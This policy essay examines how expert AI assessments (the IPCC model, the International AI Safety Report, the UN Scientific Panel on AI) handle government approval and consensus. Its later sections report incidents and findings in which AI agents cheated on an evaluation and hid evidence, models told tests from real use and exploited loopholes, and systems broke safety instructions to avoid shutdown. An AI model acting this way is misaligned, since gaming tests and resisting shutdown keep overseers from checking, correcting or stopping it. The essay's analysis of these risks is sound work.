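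### What governments give in return

Defenders of approval can accept all of this and still think approval is worthwhile. Governments that have agreed to every sentence share ownership of the summary, as Mach and colleagues put it, and find it awkward to dismiss the findings later. Approval also gives the summary an influence that no scientific review would have alone. Scientists lose a few figures and accept some cautious wording in return, but the chapters still contain the evidence.

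One difficulty is that governments given a say over the text can't be made to stand by it. In October 2018 governments adopted a summary on global warming of 1.5 degrees after a week of disputes over issues including equity and gaps in knowledge. As Bose and Raman (2018) note in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*, the United States then refused to endorse the findings, even though it had taken part in the editing. Whether approval makes governments use a report more is a separate question.

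Another difficulty is that findings are deleted from the summary, which Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, calls the most widely read and influential part of the IPCC's writing. A deleted finding still appears in the full report, but fewer people will read it there and it will have less influence.

Critics of approval tend to overlook the advantage that outsiders can observe it. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service, is allowed to attend the sessions and describes who asked for what. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* used the Bulletin's account to argue that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the 2023 synthesis summary. EcoWatch is an environmental news site and may have been quick to see weakening, but it could name the governments involved. Outsiders would not know if an official instead sent a private comment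 to a friendly author.

The bargain seems only just defensible for climate change, where the evidence builds up over decades, authors have years to prepare, and each summary draws on thousands of pages. The UN Panel has none of these advantages. Its Preliminary Report has no underlying chapters, so any sentence that governments deleted would be lost entirely. United Nations University (2025) argues that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have developed, and months of written comments followed by a week in plenary would take up much of an annual cycle.

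The report also contains sentences of the kind that governments removed in 2014. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. A delegate from either country could object that the estimate leaves out other kinds of computing, or ask for a softer phrase about "some Member States". The United States, which opposed the Panel's appointment, could have held up any sentence in the report under the IPCC's rules.

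### Experts reporting to a treaty

Governments can have the final say on policy without controlling the text of expert assessments, as under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The parties decide who sits on the panels and what they should examine, and the panels then report their conclusions. The treaty does not provide for a session at which governments approve the wording.

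Three panels now do this work, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion, and technology and economics. The division of roles is clearest in the technology panel. When countries wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, they applied for exemptions, and a committee of the panel assessed whether farmers had workable alternatives and recommended an amount. The parties could argue against the assessment and allow a different amount, but the assessment stayed as the experts had written it, so everyone could see where the decision departed from the advice.

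This arrangement would, however, be hard to copy for AI. Ozone is a narrow subject with a limited list of chemicals, and the parties have a treaty under which they can act on the assessments. The Global Dialogue adopts no binding controls, so a government that dislikes a finding about AI has no later vote in which to overrule it. That gives the government more reason to want a say over the finding.

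### A chair who decides

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version", according to the principles and procedures set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair also appoints a group of senior advisers to support the writers.

Government nominees comment on drafts but cannot remove text. They meet at least twice for each report, and the secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a nearly final version and may have any remaining disagreement noted in a footnote or appendix.

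The nominees appear to have consented to this, since the UK government (2025) says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed on the procedures. A government may find it easier to give up a veto over a report that it did not commission and need not defend.

These rules covered only the first report and its interim version, and they called for a review before any further report. The British government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* still offered the 2024 text when officials last updated it, in July 2025, and its log of changes lists only a new list of members. The page shows no revision of the procedures for the 2026 report. Practice seems to have stayed the same, since the *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter text published between the annual reports, limits the nominees to technical feedback, as the 2026 report does. Still, a report that relies on its chair's authority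 should have a current public document that grants that authority.

The advantages of this arrangement are that one person can settle a dispute quickly and readers know who is responsible for the wording. A hostile government would have to persuade Bengio to change the text, whereas at the IPCC it can block wording by continuing to withhold its agreement.

But the chair also has authority over the writers. Under the procedures, they receive "shared credit" as contributors but have no vote. An economist who thinks a paragraph on job losses is wrong can argue with the chair, and if that fails, she can accept the paragraph or withdraw her name. Bengio has often warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, so a sceptical reader may wonder whether a cautious sentence reflects the field's view or the chair's. The writers' range of views is some protection, although the chair chose them too.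 Britain alone chose the chair. Nobody has shown that it used this to influence a finding, but governments that want a different report next time will see that they need to control the appointment.

The comments themselves are also not public. The 2024 procedures call for an open process, but they do not require anyone to publish what the nominees asked for or how the chair replied. The IPCC publishes review comments along with the authors' responses. Doing the same here would take little work, and readers could then see whether the chair made a change for good reasons or gave way to a ministry.

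### The UN Panel's discretion

Bengio has much less formal power at the UN Panel, where he is one of two elected co-chairs among forty members. The Panel claims to have "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content" of its Preliminary Report, and it accepts responsibility for publication as well as content.

Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's reports as they filter the IPCC's summaries. Formally, it is fairly clear that they could not. The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the Panel includes no step for government approval, and there is no plenary of states above the Panel that could add one.

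The Panel's discretion is less secure than this suggests. The resolution gives the Assembly no procedure for changing the text, but the Assembly never promised not to change it and can add a procedure when it reviews the Panel's terms in 2027.

Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that the Panel has not explained how it settles content when its members disagree. "Full discretion" means that nobody outside the forty members decided, but it doesn't specify who among them did. It may have been the co-chairs or the members who drafted a passage. Oweke writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel's elected leaders have to write the rules of procedure themselves. Publishing those rules would help, as would publishing the records of deliberation and replies to outside feedback that Tucker and colleagues request.

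The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already used its freedom. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event and named the companies involved, which would be hard to imagine under line-by-line approval. The Panel also promised to post later versions alongside the earlier ones. Readers will be able to see what changed, which is an easy and rather good safeguard against quiet editing by anyone.

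Governments have also gained from the Panel's freedom. Under its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any government, or even of the UN. A state that dislikes a finding can therefore ignore it without contradicting anything it has signed.

### The two-thirds compromise

Before the General Assembly settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a middle course in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Their plan would place a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government under a council of 40 member states that the Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

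The experts would write the annual report, and their text would be the default. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but the council would need a two-thirds majority to change the wording. The council would also approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. Morse and colleagues expect states to publicise and use a report they had a hand in, and compare the footnotes to the reservations a state may attach to a treaty.

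With all 40 states voting, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so one objecting state, or even 13, could neither amend a sentence nor stop the report. This would fix the IPCC's worst weakness. Under such a rule, the income figures of 2014 might well have survived, with a few footnotes recording governments' objections.

But the proposal also removes the power that the IPCC's authors have to refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, however many governments favour it. Under the two-thirds rule as Morse and colleagues state it, 27 governments can overrule the experts, and the only test is the number of votes. Such a majority is plausible, because the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented makes up more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. Its members disagree about many things, but they often negotiate together and might also vote together on a question such as who benefits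 from open AI models. Rich countries could find allies on other questions.

The vote on the whole report is also a problem, because if adoption needs 27 votes, 14 states can block it. Those states may be too few to amend a sentence about, say, government surveillance, but they can threaten to vote against the whole report unless the experts change the sentence themselves. With the Global Dialogue a week away and no other report to present, the experts would be tempted to agree. The change would then appear in the experts' own draft, and no vote would record who had asked for it.

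Both faults have remedies. The council could lose its vote on the finished report, so that the experts' text would be published on the due date with whatever amendments had passed. The experts could be allowed to reject any amendment that the evidence contradicts, as IPCC authors are. The council could also print each amendment beside the wording it replaced, so that readers could compare what the experts wrote with what the states preferred. Morse and colleagues would already allow some of this comparison, since they would let the working groups publish preliminary drafts of their own reports without asking the council.

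A council with these limits would do little more than comment in public, and states may not think that worth holding an election for. But if governments ask for a voice at the 2027 review, such a council would still be a better way to give them one than a plenary in which any government could block a sentence.

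## What a consensus report claims, and what consensus costs

Whoever controls the text of an assessment must decide how much agreement a sentence needs before it goes in. Neither of the two AI bodies claims that every expert behind its report believes everything in it, though a reader may assume so.

### Four kinds of agreement

The strongest claim a group can make is unanimity, meaning that every member accepts every sentence. Each member then has a veto, so the text can go no further than the most reluctant member allows. Governments have this veto over the IPCC's summaries, and a panel of experts could give its own members the same veto.

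A report has broad consensus when its authors generally agree with it, though none need endorse every point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose this standard for its Preliminary Report. According to the disclaimer, "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral".

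This standard leaves open how many members support any particular sentence. If half of the forty members reject the same ten sentences in a 100-sentence report, every member still agrees with at least 90 percent of it. Those ten sentences would probably be about contested risks, where a government most needs to know how many experts agree. Tucker and colleagues therefore want the Panel to publish the threshold it uses.

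A group can also adopt the majority's view and let dissenting members publish their reasons alongside it, as judges do in many appeal courts. Or a chair can describe the competing views and leave the question open. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in May 2024, does this for the pace of AI progress. According to the report, some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely course, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. People on both sides can accept that as a fair description of the dispute, but a minister who reads it doesn't learn how many experts hold each view.

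The International AI Safety Report combines a chair's summary with footnotes or an appendix where nominees may record dissent. Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, the writers must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

Only the nominees may record a dissent, so a ministry official can do so but the economist who drafted the paragraph can't. It would make more sense to let the writers dissent too, since their objections are more likely to be about the evidence.

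The contributors' names do not necessarily signal endorsement either. The first full *International AI Safety Report* includes a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) softened this to "does not necessarily represent" in that year's edition. So even Bengio, who as chair has the final say over the text, does not present every sentence as his own opinion. This is reasonable if the sentences describe the research literature, but then the agreement of a hundred experts means only that they helped to describe it.

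### Whether any nominee has recorded a dissent

At least one nominee seems to have used the option. The UK government's interim report has a one-page section headed "Differing views" after the chair's note. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no such section, although a nominee's objection could also appear in a footnote.

The disagreements had not gone away by 2025. The interim report says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2025 report repeats the phrase. Perhaps the chair found wording that every nominee could accept. Nominees may also have gained more from a private comment, which could change the text, than from a footnote showing that they had failed to change it. A government may also not want its nominee to be the only one who objects.

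### Forty experts and four ways to report them

The rule an expert panel uses to combine its members' estimates can greatly change the figure it reports. In an invented example, forty experts estimate the chance that some harmful outcome will happen within ten years. Ten put it at 2 percent, twenty at 10 percent and ten at 40 percent. The mean is 15.5 percent and the median, the middle estimate, is 10 percent, but the highest lower bound that all forty would accept is 2 percent.

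| Rule | What the report might print | What a policymaker would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | "The chance is at least 2 percent." | Thirty of the forty think it is at least five times as high. |
| Broad consensus | "The chance is about 10 percent." | Half the experts hold a very different view, and ten of them think the chance is four times as high. |
| Majority with recorded dissent | "The chance is about 10 percent", with notes in which the other two groups give their figures and reasons. | Very little, but she must judge between the groups herself. |
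| Chair's summary | "Experts disagree, but most consider the outcome unlikely." | She can't tell how far apart the experts are or how many hold each view. |

Only twenty experts hold the 10 percent view, just short of a majority. But thirty would accept "at least 10 percent" and thirty would accept "at most 10 percent", so a majority vote on each bound would settle on 10 percent. A chair could truthfully write that three-quarters of the experts put the chance at 10 percent or less, or that three-quarters put it at 10 percent or more, and the two sentences would give quite different impressions.

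The unanimous version might give no number and say only that the outcome "may" happen, which all forty experts could sign. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses this word in its executive summary when it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Experts who think catastrophe very unlikely and experts who expect it can both accept that sentence.

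The choice of rule can change what a government ought to do. Suppose the outcome would cost a country $100 billion and a safeguard that reliably prevents it costs $12 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion at the lower bound of 2 percent, $10 billion at the median of 10 percent, and $15.5 billion at the mean of 15.5 percent, so the safeguard is worth buying only at the mean. A policymaker with no reason to trust one expert over another might reasonably use the mean, but a report that gave only the lower bound or the median would lead her to refuse the safeguard.

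When the harm is severe, a drafting process that loses the views of the most worried experts distorts the expected loss more than one that loses the views of the least worried. Removing the ten lowest estimates raises the panel's mean by 4.5 points to 20 percent, while removing the ten highest lowers it by about 8 points to 7.3 percent. The ten most worried experts are a quarter of the panel but account for almost two-thirds of the mean.

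The choice of mean also affects the decision. Some forecasters convert each probability into odds and take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest estimates in a case like this. Here the result is about 10.2 percent, which again makes the safeguard too expensive. Since reasonable methods of combining the estimates lead to opposite decisions, a report does best to print how many experts gave each estimate.

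### The case that consensus understates serious risks

Climate scientists have argued that real assessments neglect the more worrying possibilities. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, that numerical estimates of those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds, and that more extreme possibilities could be left out or seem less important than they were.

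Their main example was sea level. In its 2007 report the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because models could not yet represent it well. The report disclosed the omission and warned that a larger rise could not be ruled out. But a planner who used only the numbers would have prepared for at most 59 centimetres, without accounting for the process that worried many ice researchers. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted assessments to make more use of other evidence in such cases, including ancient climates and structured expert judgement.

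*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with later observations. It found that scientists had underestimated some important changes, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice, and that overestimates were less common. It also examined how scientists had handled ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It concluded that scientists lean towards the less alarming prediction, and suggested that professional norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation are part of the reason. Scientists who follow these norms will demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one.

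This is good evidence that climate assessments have sometimes been too mild, but weaker evidence that consensus was the cause. The norms that Brysse and colleagues describe would also affect a scientist writing alone. They chose their cases rather than sampling projections at random. Oppenheimer was an author of both papers. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction, overstating how fast the Himalayan glaciers would melt, and that error got through the same kind of process.

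Experts have underestimated AI too. In a note to the first full International AI Safety Report, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. But faster progress doesn't prove that an assessment understated the risks, and the experts' mistaken forecasts were their own, not the result of seeking agreement.

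The Panel's method could lead it to understate risks. When the Preliminary Report came out, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. Scientists are cautious in this sense when they leave out claims they can't yet support. That standard can exclude a warning about a new risk that a safety engineer would include, because safety engineers take a danger seriously before anyone has proved it.

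When Ressa summarised the findings for the same reporters, however, she said that "control is not guaranteed", and the executive summary warns of catastrophe. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence. So any tendency the Panel may have towards the least dramatic conclusion did not keep catastrophic risk out of the report. It may have affected how precisely the Panel described that risk, since the Panel could write "may" without committing to a number.

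### Agreement that comes from the choice of experts

Experts may also agree because somebody chose people who already agreed. Such selection could make a report too alarming as easily as too mild. The choice of experts matters a great deal because views on advanced AI vary so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe.

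The survey's author treats this as a gap in knowledge and says that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. The knowledge may well make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read the research. Either way, a panel filled with safety researchers will probably produce higher estimates than one filled with other computer scientists, even if every member is honest and takes no instructions.

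Suppose that, in the invented example, the person who picks the panel replaces five of the experts who estimated 40 percent with five who estimate 2 percent. The median stays at 10 percent, but the mean falls from 15.5 to 10.75 percent, and the $12 billion safeguard is no longer worth buying. The mean reflects the worried minority's view but can be shifted by changing a few members, while the median is harder to shift but conceals that view. A government that cares about severe risks therefore has reason to examine how the members were chosen, especially if the report gives only an average.

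Deference could produce agreement even on a well-chosen panel. Bengio is one of the most prominent researchers in AI, and a UN Panel member who specialises in education or farming may reasonably accept his judgement on whether people could lose control of AI systems. But if thirty members do so, the report presents one person's judgement on that question as the view of the whole group. Outsiders can't tell from a joint text whether this happened, because thirty members who each reached the same view independently would have signed the same text.

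### What a lay reader gets from consensus

Consensus still helps readers who can't judge the evidence themselves. A minister will not read the studies behind the Preliminary Report. If experts from the United States, China and Russia all accept that nobody can yet reliably control highly autonomous AI, she need not suspect that one country or school of thought invented the problem. If the report gave her forty separate opinions, she would have to choose among them, and she might choose the one that suited her budget.

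*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) answers the objection that experts are too divided to reach consensus. NeurIPS is one of the largest AI research conferences. The paper acknowledges immense disagreement, with some experts expecting AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others regarding it as an important but normal technology. But it argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC and reached consensus through sustained effort.

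The paper also argues that people who disagree about a risk can agree on how to find out more, such as by building better ways to measure it. Its example comes from the International AI Safety Report, whose writers found high-level consensus that people should judge open AI models by their "marginal" risk, the danger that releasing a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with other tools. Experts can accept this standard and still disagree about how large the marginal risk is now.

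Agreement of this kind is useful, but it can't replace an estimate. All forty experts in the example might support a study that would show whether the group at 2 percent or the group at 40 percent was closer to the truth. The policymaker should probably pay for it. But if she must decide about the safeguard before the study ends, she needs to know what the experts think now.

The comparison with climate science also supports less than the paper claims. Climate scientists had decades of measurements of one physical system and time to see which predictions failed, while AI researchers are often assessing systems that nobody has built yet. More meetings may help AI researchers understand one another's assumptions, but without new evidence they may agree only by making their statements vaguer.

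### The complaint about smoothed disagreement

Tucker and colleagues (2026) made this complaint about the Preliminary Report a week after it appeared. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, but in their view it presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They expect forty people from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and they think an independent panel is valuable because it can show where its members disagree. They quote the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", but the Panel wrote only that members don't have to endorse every point.

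The complaint is unfair to some parts of the report. In its section on the economy, the Panel says that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". For example, researchers with conservative forecasts expect AI to add less than 1 percent over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel also reports the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and adds that respondents disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance.

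This is close to an ideal way to report a dispute, because a finance minister learns how far apart the forecasts are, where a broad group of experts places the middle of the range, and which question divides them. The Panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and how much AI helps private groups make biological weapons.

But these passages describe disagreement among researchers in general and don't show whether the Panel's own members disagreed, or about what. When the Panel writes that it lacks the evidence for a confident conclusion, all forty members may be equally unsure, or half may be confident that a danger is real and half that it isn't. In either case a government needs more research, but if the Panel is split, the government also needs to hear each side's reasons.

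Ressa's account of the method strengthens the complaint. If the Panel included only findings with broad consensus, it may have left out findings that a large minority considered well supported, and readers can't know what those were. She gave her account before Tucker and colleagues published their criticism, so it was not a reply to them, but it does explain the choice. The Panel had little time for its first report, so a short list of findings that most members would defend was sensible, though lack of time will be a weaker reason for the next annual report.

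### How a report can show disagreement

Tucker and colleagues recommend calibrated language, in which each term for confidence or likelihood has a fixed meaning. The IPCC has used such terms for years. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "unlikely" means at most 33 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. It rates confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. The Preliminary Report opens without such a scale, so readers must guess how much danger "may" implies.

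Calibrated terms work less well when their definitions are elsewhere in the document. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report, and the volunteers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers did better when the numbers appeared beside the words. A single term also hides disagreement among experts. In the example, the median falls just within "very unlikely" and the mean within "unlikely", but neither term would show that ten experts think the chance is 40 percent.

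Publishing the range of expert judgement deals with this problem. Members could record their estimates privately before and after discussing them, and the Panel could publish both sets without names. Readers would then see the minority's estimates and whether the discussion had moved everyone towards one figure, although good arguments could cause that as well as deference.

Such numbers can look more exact than they are, especially for an event that has never happened. The members would also have to define the outcome, because an expert who takes "losing control" to mean a brief accident will give a much higher figure than one who takes it to mean a permanent takeover. A range of outcomes also needs some indication of how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to add more specific scenarios and forecasts to the 2026 report.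 But in their executive summary they say only that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so a minister can't tell which of the three to prepare for first.

Unlike numbers, minority statements give reasons. Morse and colleagues proposed something similar for the UN Panel, whose experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions" in the annual report. An expert could then agree to the report because it presented her view fairly, even if most of her colleagues rejected that view. The experts would still have to decide which positions are credible, and a majority could use that decision to exclude an awkward colleague's view.

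Recorded dissent can also mislead. If one member of forty gets as much space as the other thirty-nine, readers may think the field is evenly divided, and lobbyists will be able to quote the dissent. The Panel could reduce this risk by printing the number of members who support each statement and requiring them to cite evidence. It could also require a minimum number of signatures. A minimum of four out of forty would protect a serious minority but silence a single expert who happened to be right, so a lone member should at least be able to add a short signed footnote.

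## What expert panels have agreed about the risks of advanced AI

Experts who do not represent any state have agreed on a good deal about advanced AI, mainly in three documents from 2026: the second full International AI Safety Report (February), the UN Panel's Preliminary Report (July) and the Panel's first thematic brief (September). All three report that AI systems sometimes get round the tests meant to check them, so a good test result is weak evidence that a system is safe. The experts have not agreed on how likely a catastrophe is.

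### Who wrote the documents, and how quickly

Bengio's team spent about a year on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Planning began in February 2025, and the writers used evidence that was public before December. More than thirty people wrote the text, nearly all of them at institutions in North America or Europe. The government nominees and senior advisers came from a wider range of countries. The advisers held very different views. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers.

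The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months to prepare its Preliminary Report. It first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and its members did most of their work online.

Small errors in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggest that its members had little time for checking. The panel writes that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose by 1,000 percent, from between 20 and 30 to 423, but that is a rise of at least 1,300 percent. In the executive summary, it writes that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the chapter on the economy, it gives the figure as roughly 60 percent and the starting year as 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. Neither error affects a finding about risk, but the panel's forty members evidently agreed to the report without each checking its figures.

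The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September in the name of all forty members. Its announcement does not include the number of members who approved each finding.

### Misuse

Both expert groups report that people already use AI to make fake sexual images and that criminals use it to help with cyberattacks. Bengio's team adds that nobody has systematic data on how common or severe many of these harms are.

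The evidence on hacking is more precise. The International AI Safety Report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In July the UN Panel cited a test in which agents must reproduce known flaws across 1,507 tasks. The best systems succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent a year earlier. The same skill helps defenders find and repair flaws. The International AI Safety Report considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the Panel thinks the answer depends partly on how quickly defenders adopt AI.

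The experts are much less definite about biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. That is a reason for caution, but it reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models. The UN Panel goes a little further and reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, though it considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. A health ministry can conclude from these findings that it should prepare, but it cannot work out from them how much to spend.

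The September brief adds little on misuse, because its subject is agents that caused harm without a malicious user.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, said in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The panel went further when it announced its brief in September, finding that stopping the summer's incident is no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control even today.

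The apparent shift across the three statements, from "not yet" to "perhaps already" in seven months, reflects both new evidence and a change in the definition of "loss of control". The February report covers nothing after November 2025. Bengio's team uses the term for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In the brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The summer's incident does not meet the February definition, because people stopped it, but it could well meet the September one, so the two statements could both be true at the same time.

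About 1,200 of the agents involved in the incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period under review, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* includes passages in which the Panel distinguishes between two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent usually helps. A misaligned system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and making it more competent can make the problem worse, because it gets better at pursuing that goal. The Panel considers the incident a documented case of misalignment. The agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation, which their developers had not asked them to do, and went to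 great lengths to hide the evidence.

A sceptic could answer that people made the important mistakes. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* notes that the lack of guardrails in the test was a design choice, and asks about the human role in starting the agents' actions and the time people took to stop them. The Panel accepts much of this, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. But it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions.

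The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better security would have contained these agents. If the Panel is right about training, better security will work less well as agents learn to understand and plan around safeguards. One incident can't show how often training has this effect, although Bengio said it was not an isolated observation.

### The limits of testing

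The experts agree most clearly about testing. Bengio's team reported in February that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The team also described an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release.

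The UN Panel reached the same conclusion in July and added other reasons. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Tests of a single agent can miss what happens when several agents interact. The companies whose models need testing also largely design the safety tests themselves.

Within months of the February report, AI agents cheated on an evaluation and harmed another company in the process. Bengio's team had not predicted the break-in, but it had described the behaviour behind it. A government that took the warning seriously would have had good reason to ask AI companies how they ran their tests. This is probably the best evidence so far that consensus statements by independent experts can be useful.

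### How specific the agreed statements are

The agreed statements include findings of fact, statements that some guarantee is missing, and forecasts. The table gives an example of each from the three documents.

| Document | Finding of fact | Missing guarantee | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | An AI agent found 77 percent of the software vulnerabilities in one competition. | Tests before release do not reliably predict risk. | Progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or speed up dramatically. |
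| Preliminary Report | In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. | Nobody can guarantee scientifically that agents will follow instructions. | If recent progress continues, agents will soon do programming tasks that take people days or weeks. |
| Thematic brief | OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned. | Stopping this incident does not assure control of more capable agents. | The Panel does not predict severe loss of control. |

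An opponent can check a panel's findings of fact. Experts can more easily sign a statement that there are no guarantees about AI agents, because nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand either. But engineers know roughly how often bridges fail, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Such a statement is therefore useful against a company that claims to have its agents under control, since the company must then prove its claim. It is much less useful to a government that must choose between a cheap safeguard and an expensive one.

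Some of these statements also rest on older evidence than their prominence suggests. In its governance chapter, the UN Panel writes that methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped", a milder description than "lacking", the word in its executive summary. It cites a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. For the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, it cites a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues. Both works may still be right, but they predate the agents that most concern the Panel and don't show how often today's agents break their instructions.

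The experts also agreed that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, lists among the Panel's central findings. The Panel has numbers for capabilities, such as a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It offers no comparable measure for safeguards. The claim is plausible, and the incident at OpenAI supports it, but nobody can tell from it how much the gap grew last year.

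The experts commit themselves least in their forecasts. "Soon" gives no date, and a prediction that progress could slow, continue or accelerate is almost impossible to get wrong. The brief is more careful. In it, the Panel declines to predict severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. Bengio explained why at an event in New York that day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the second. So a government can expect a panel to agree on what has gone wrong and what nobody can yet promise, but not to estimate how likely future harms are.

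### Whether experts from rival states signed the same claims

The Preliminary Report warns of catastrophic outcomes and of AI agents that violate instructions. All forty listed members put their names to it, including two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian, an Iranian, an Israeli, an Indian and a Pakistani.

Whether they all accept the same claims is less certain, because the Panel's standard of broad consensus lets a member reject individual points. A member who doubted a statistic on coding tools, for example, could still easily affirm broad agreement with the findings. That would be much harder for a member who thought the warning about control was baseless, because the warning takes up much of the executive summary's main paragraph on future risks. The American, Chinese and Russian members therefore probably accept the general warning, but nobody outside the Panel can tell whether they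 accept each sentence of it.

Where the members work also affects what their agreement shows about expert opinion in their home countries. The Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, works at an American university, so her agreement is weak evidence of what experts in Iran would accept. The two Chinese members lead institutes in China. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, directs ZJ Lab, and Haitao Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The Fudan article praises the Panel for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" in a very short time, and repeats its warnings about deceptive models and loss of control without objecting to them. At least one group of Chinese academics evidently did not regard these warnings as an American or European idea.

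Agreement on loss of control is a fairly easy test of independence, however, because the finding accuses no government. In the brief, the company at fault is American, so a Chinese or Russian member gave up nothing by signing. One finding in the Preliminary Report is a harder test. The Panel, which includes experts from China and Russia, cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and it suggests that state control of the media may shape AI outputs through training data. But the Panel names none of these countries, although it names the United States and China when it describes who owns the world's computing power.

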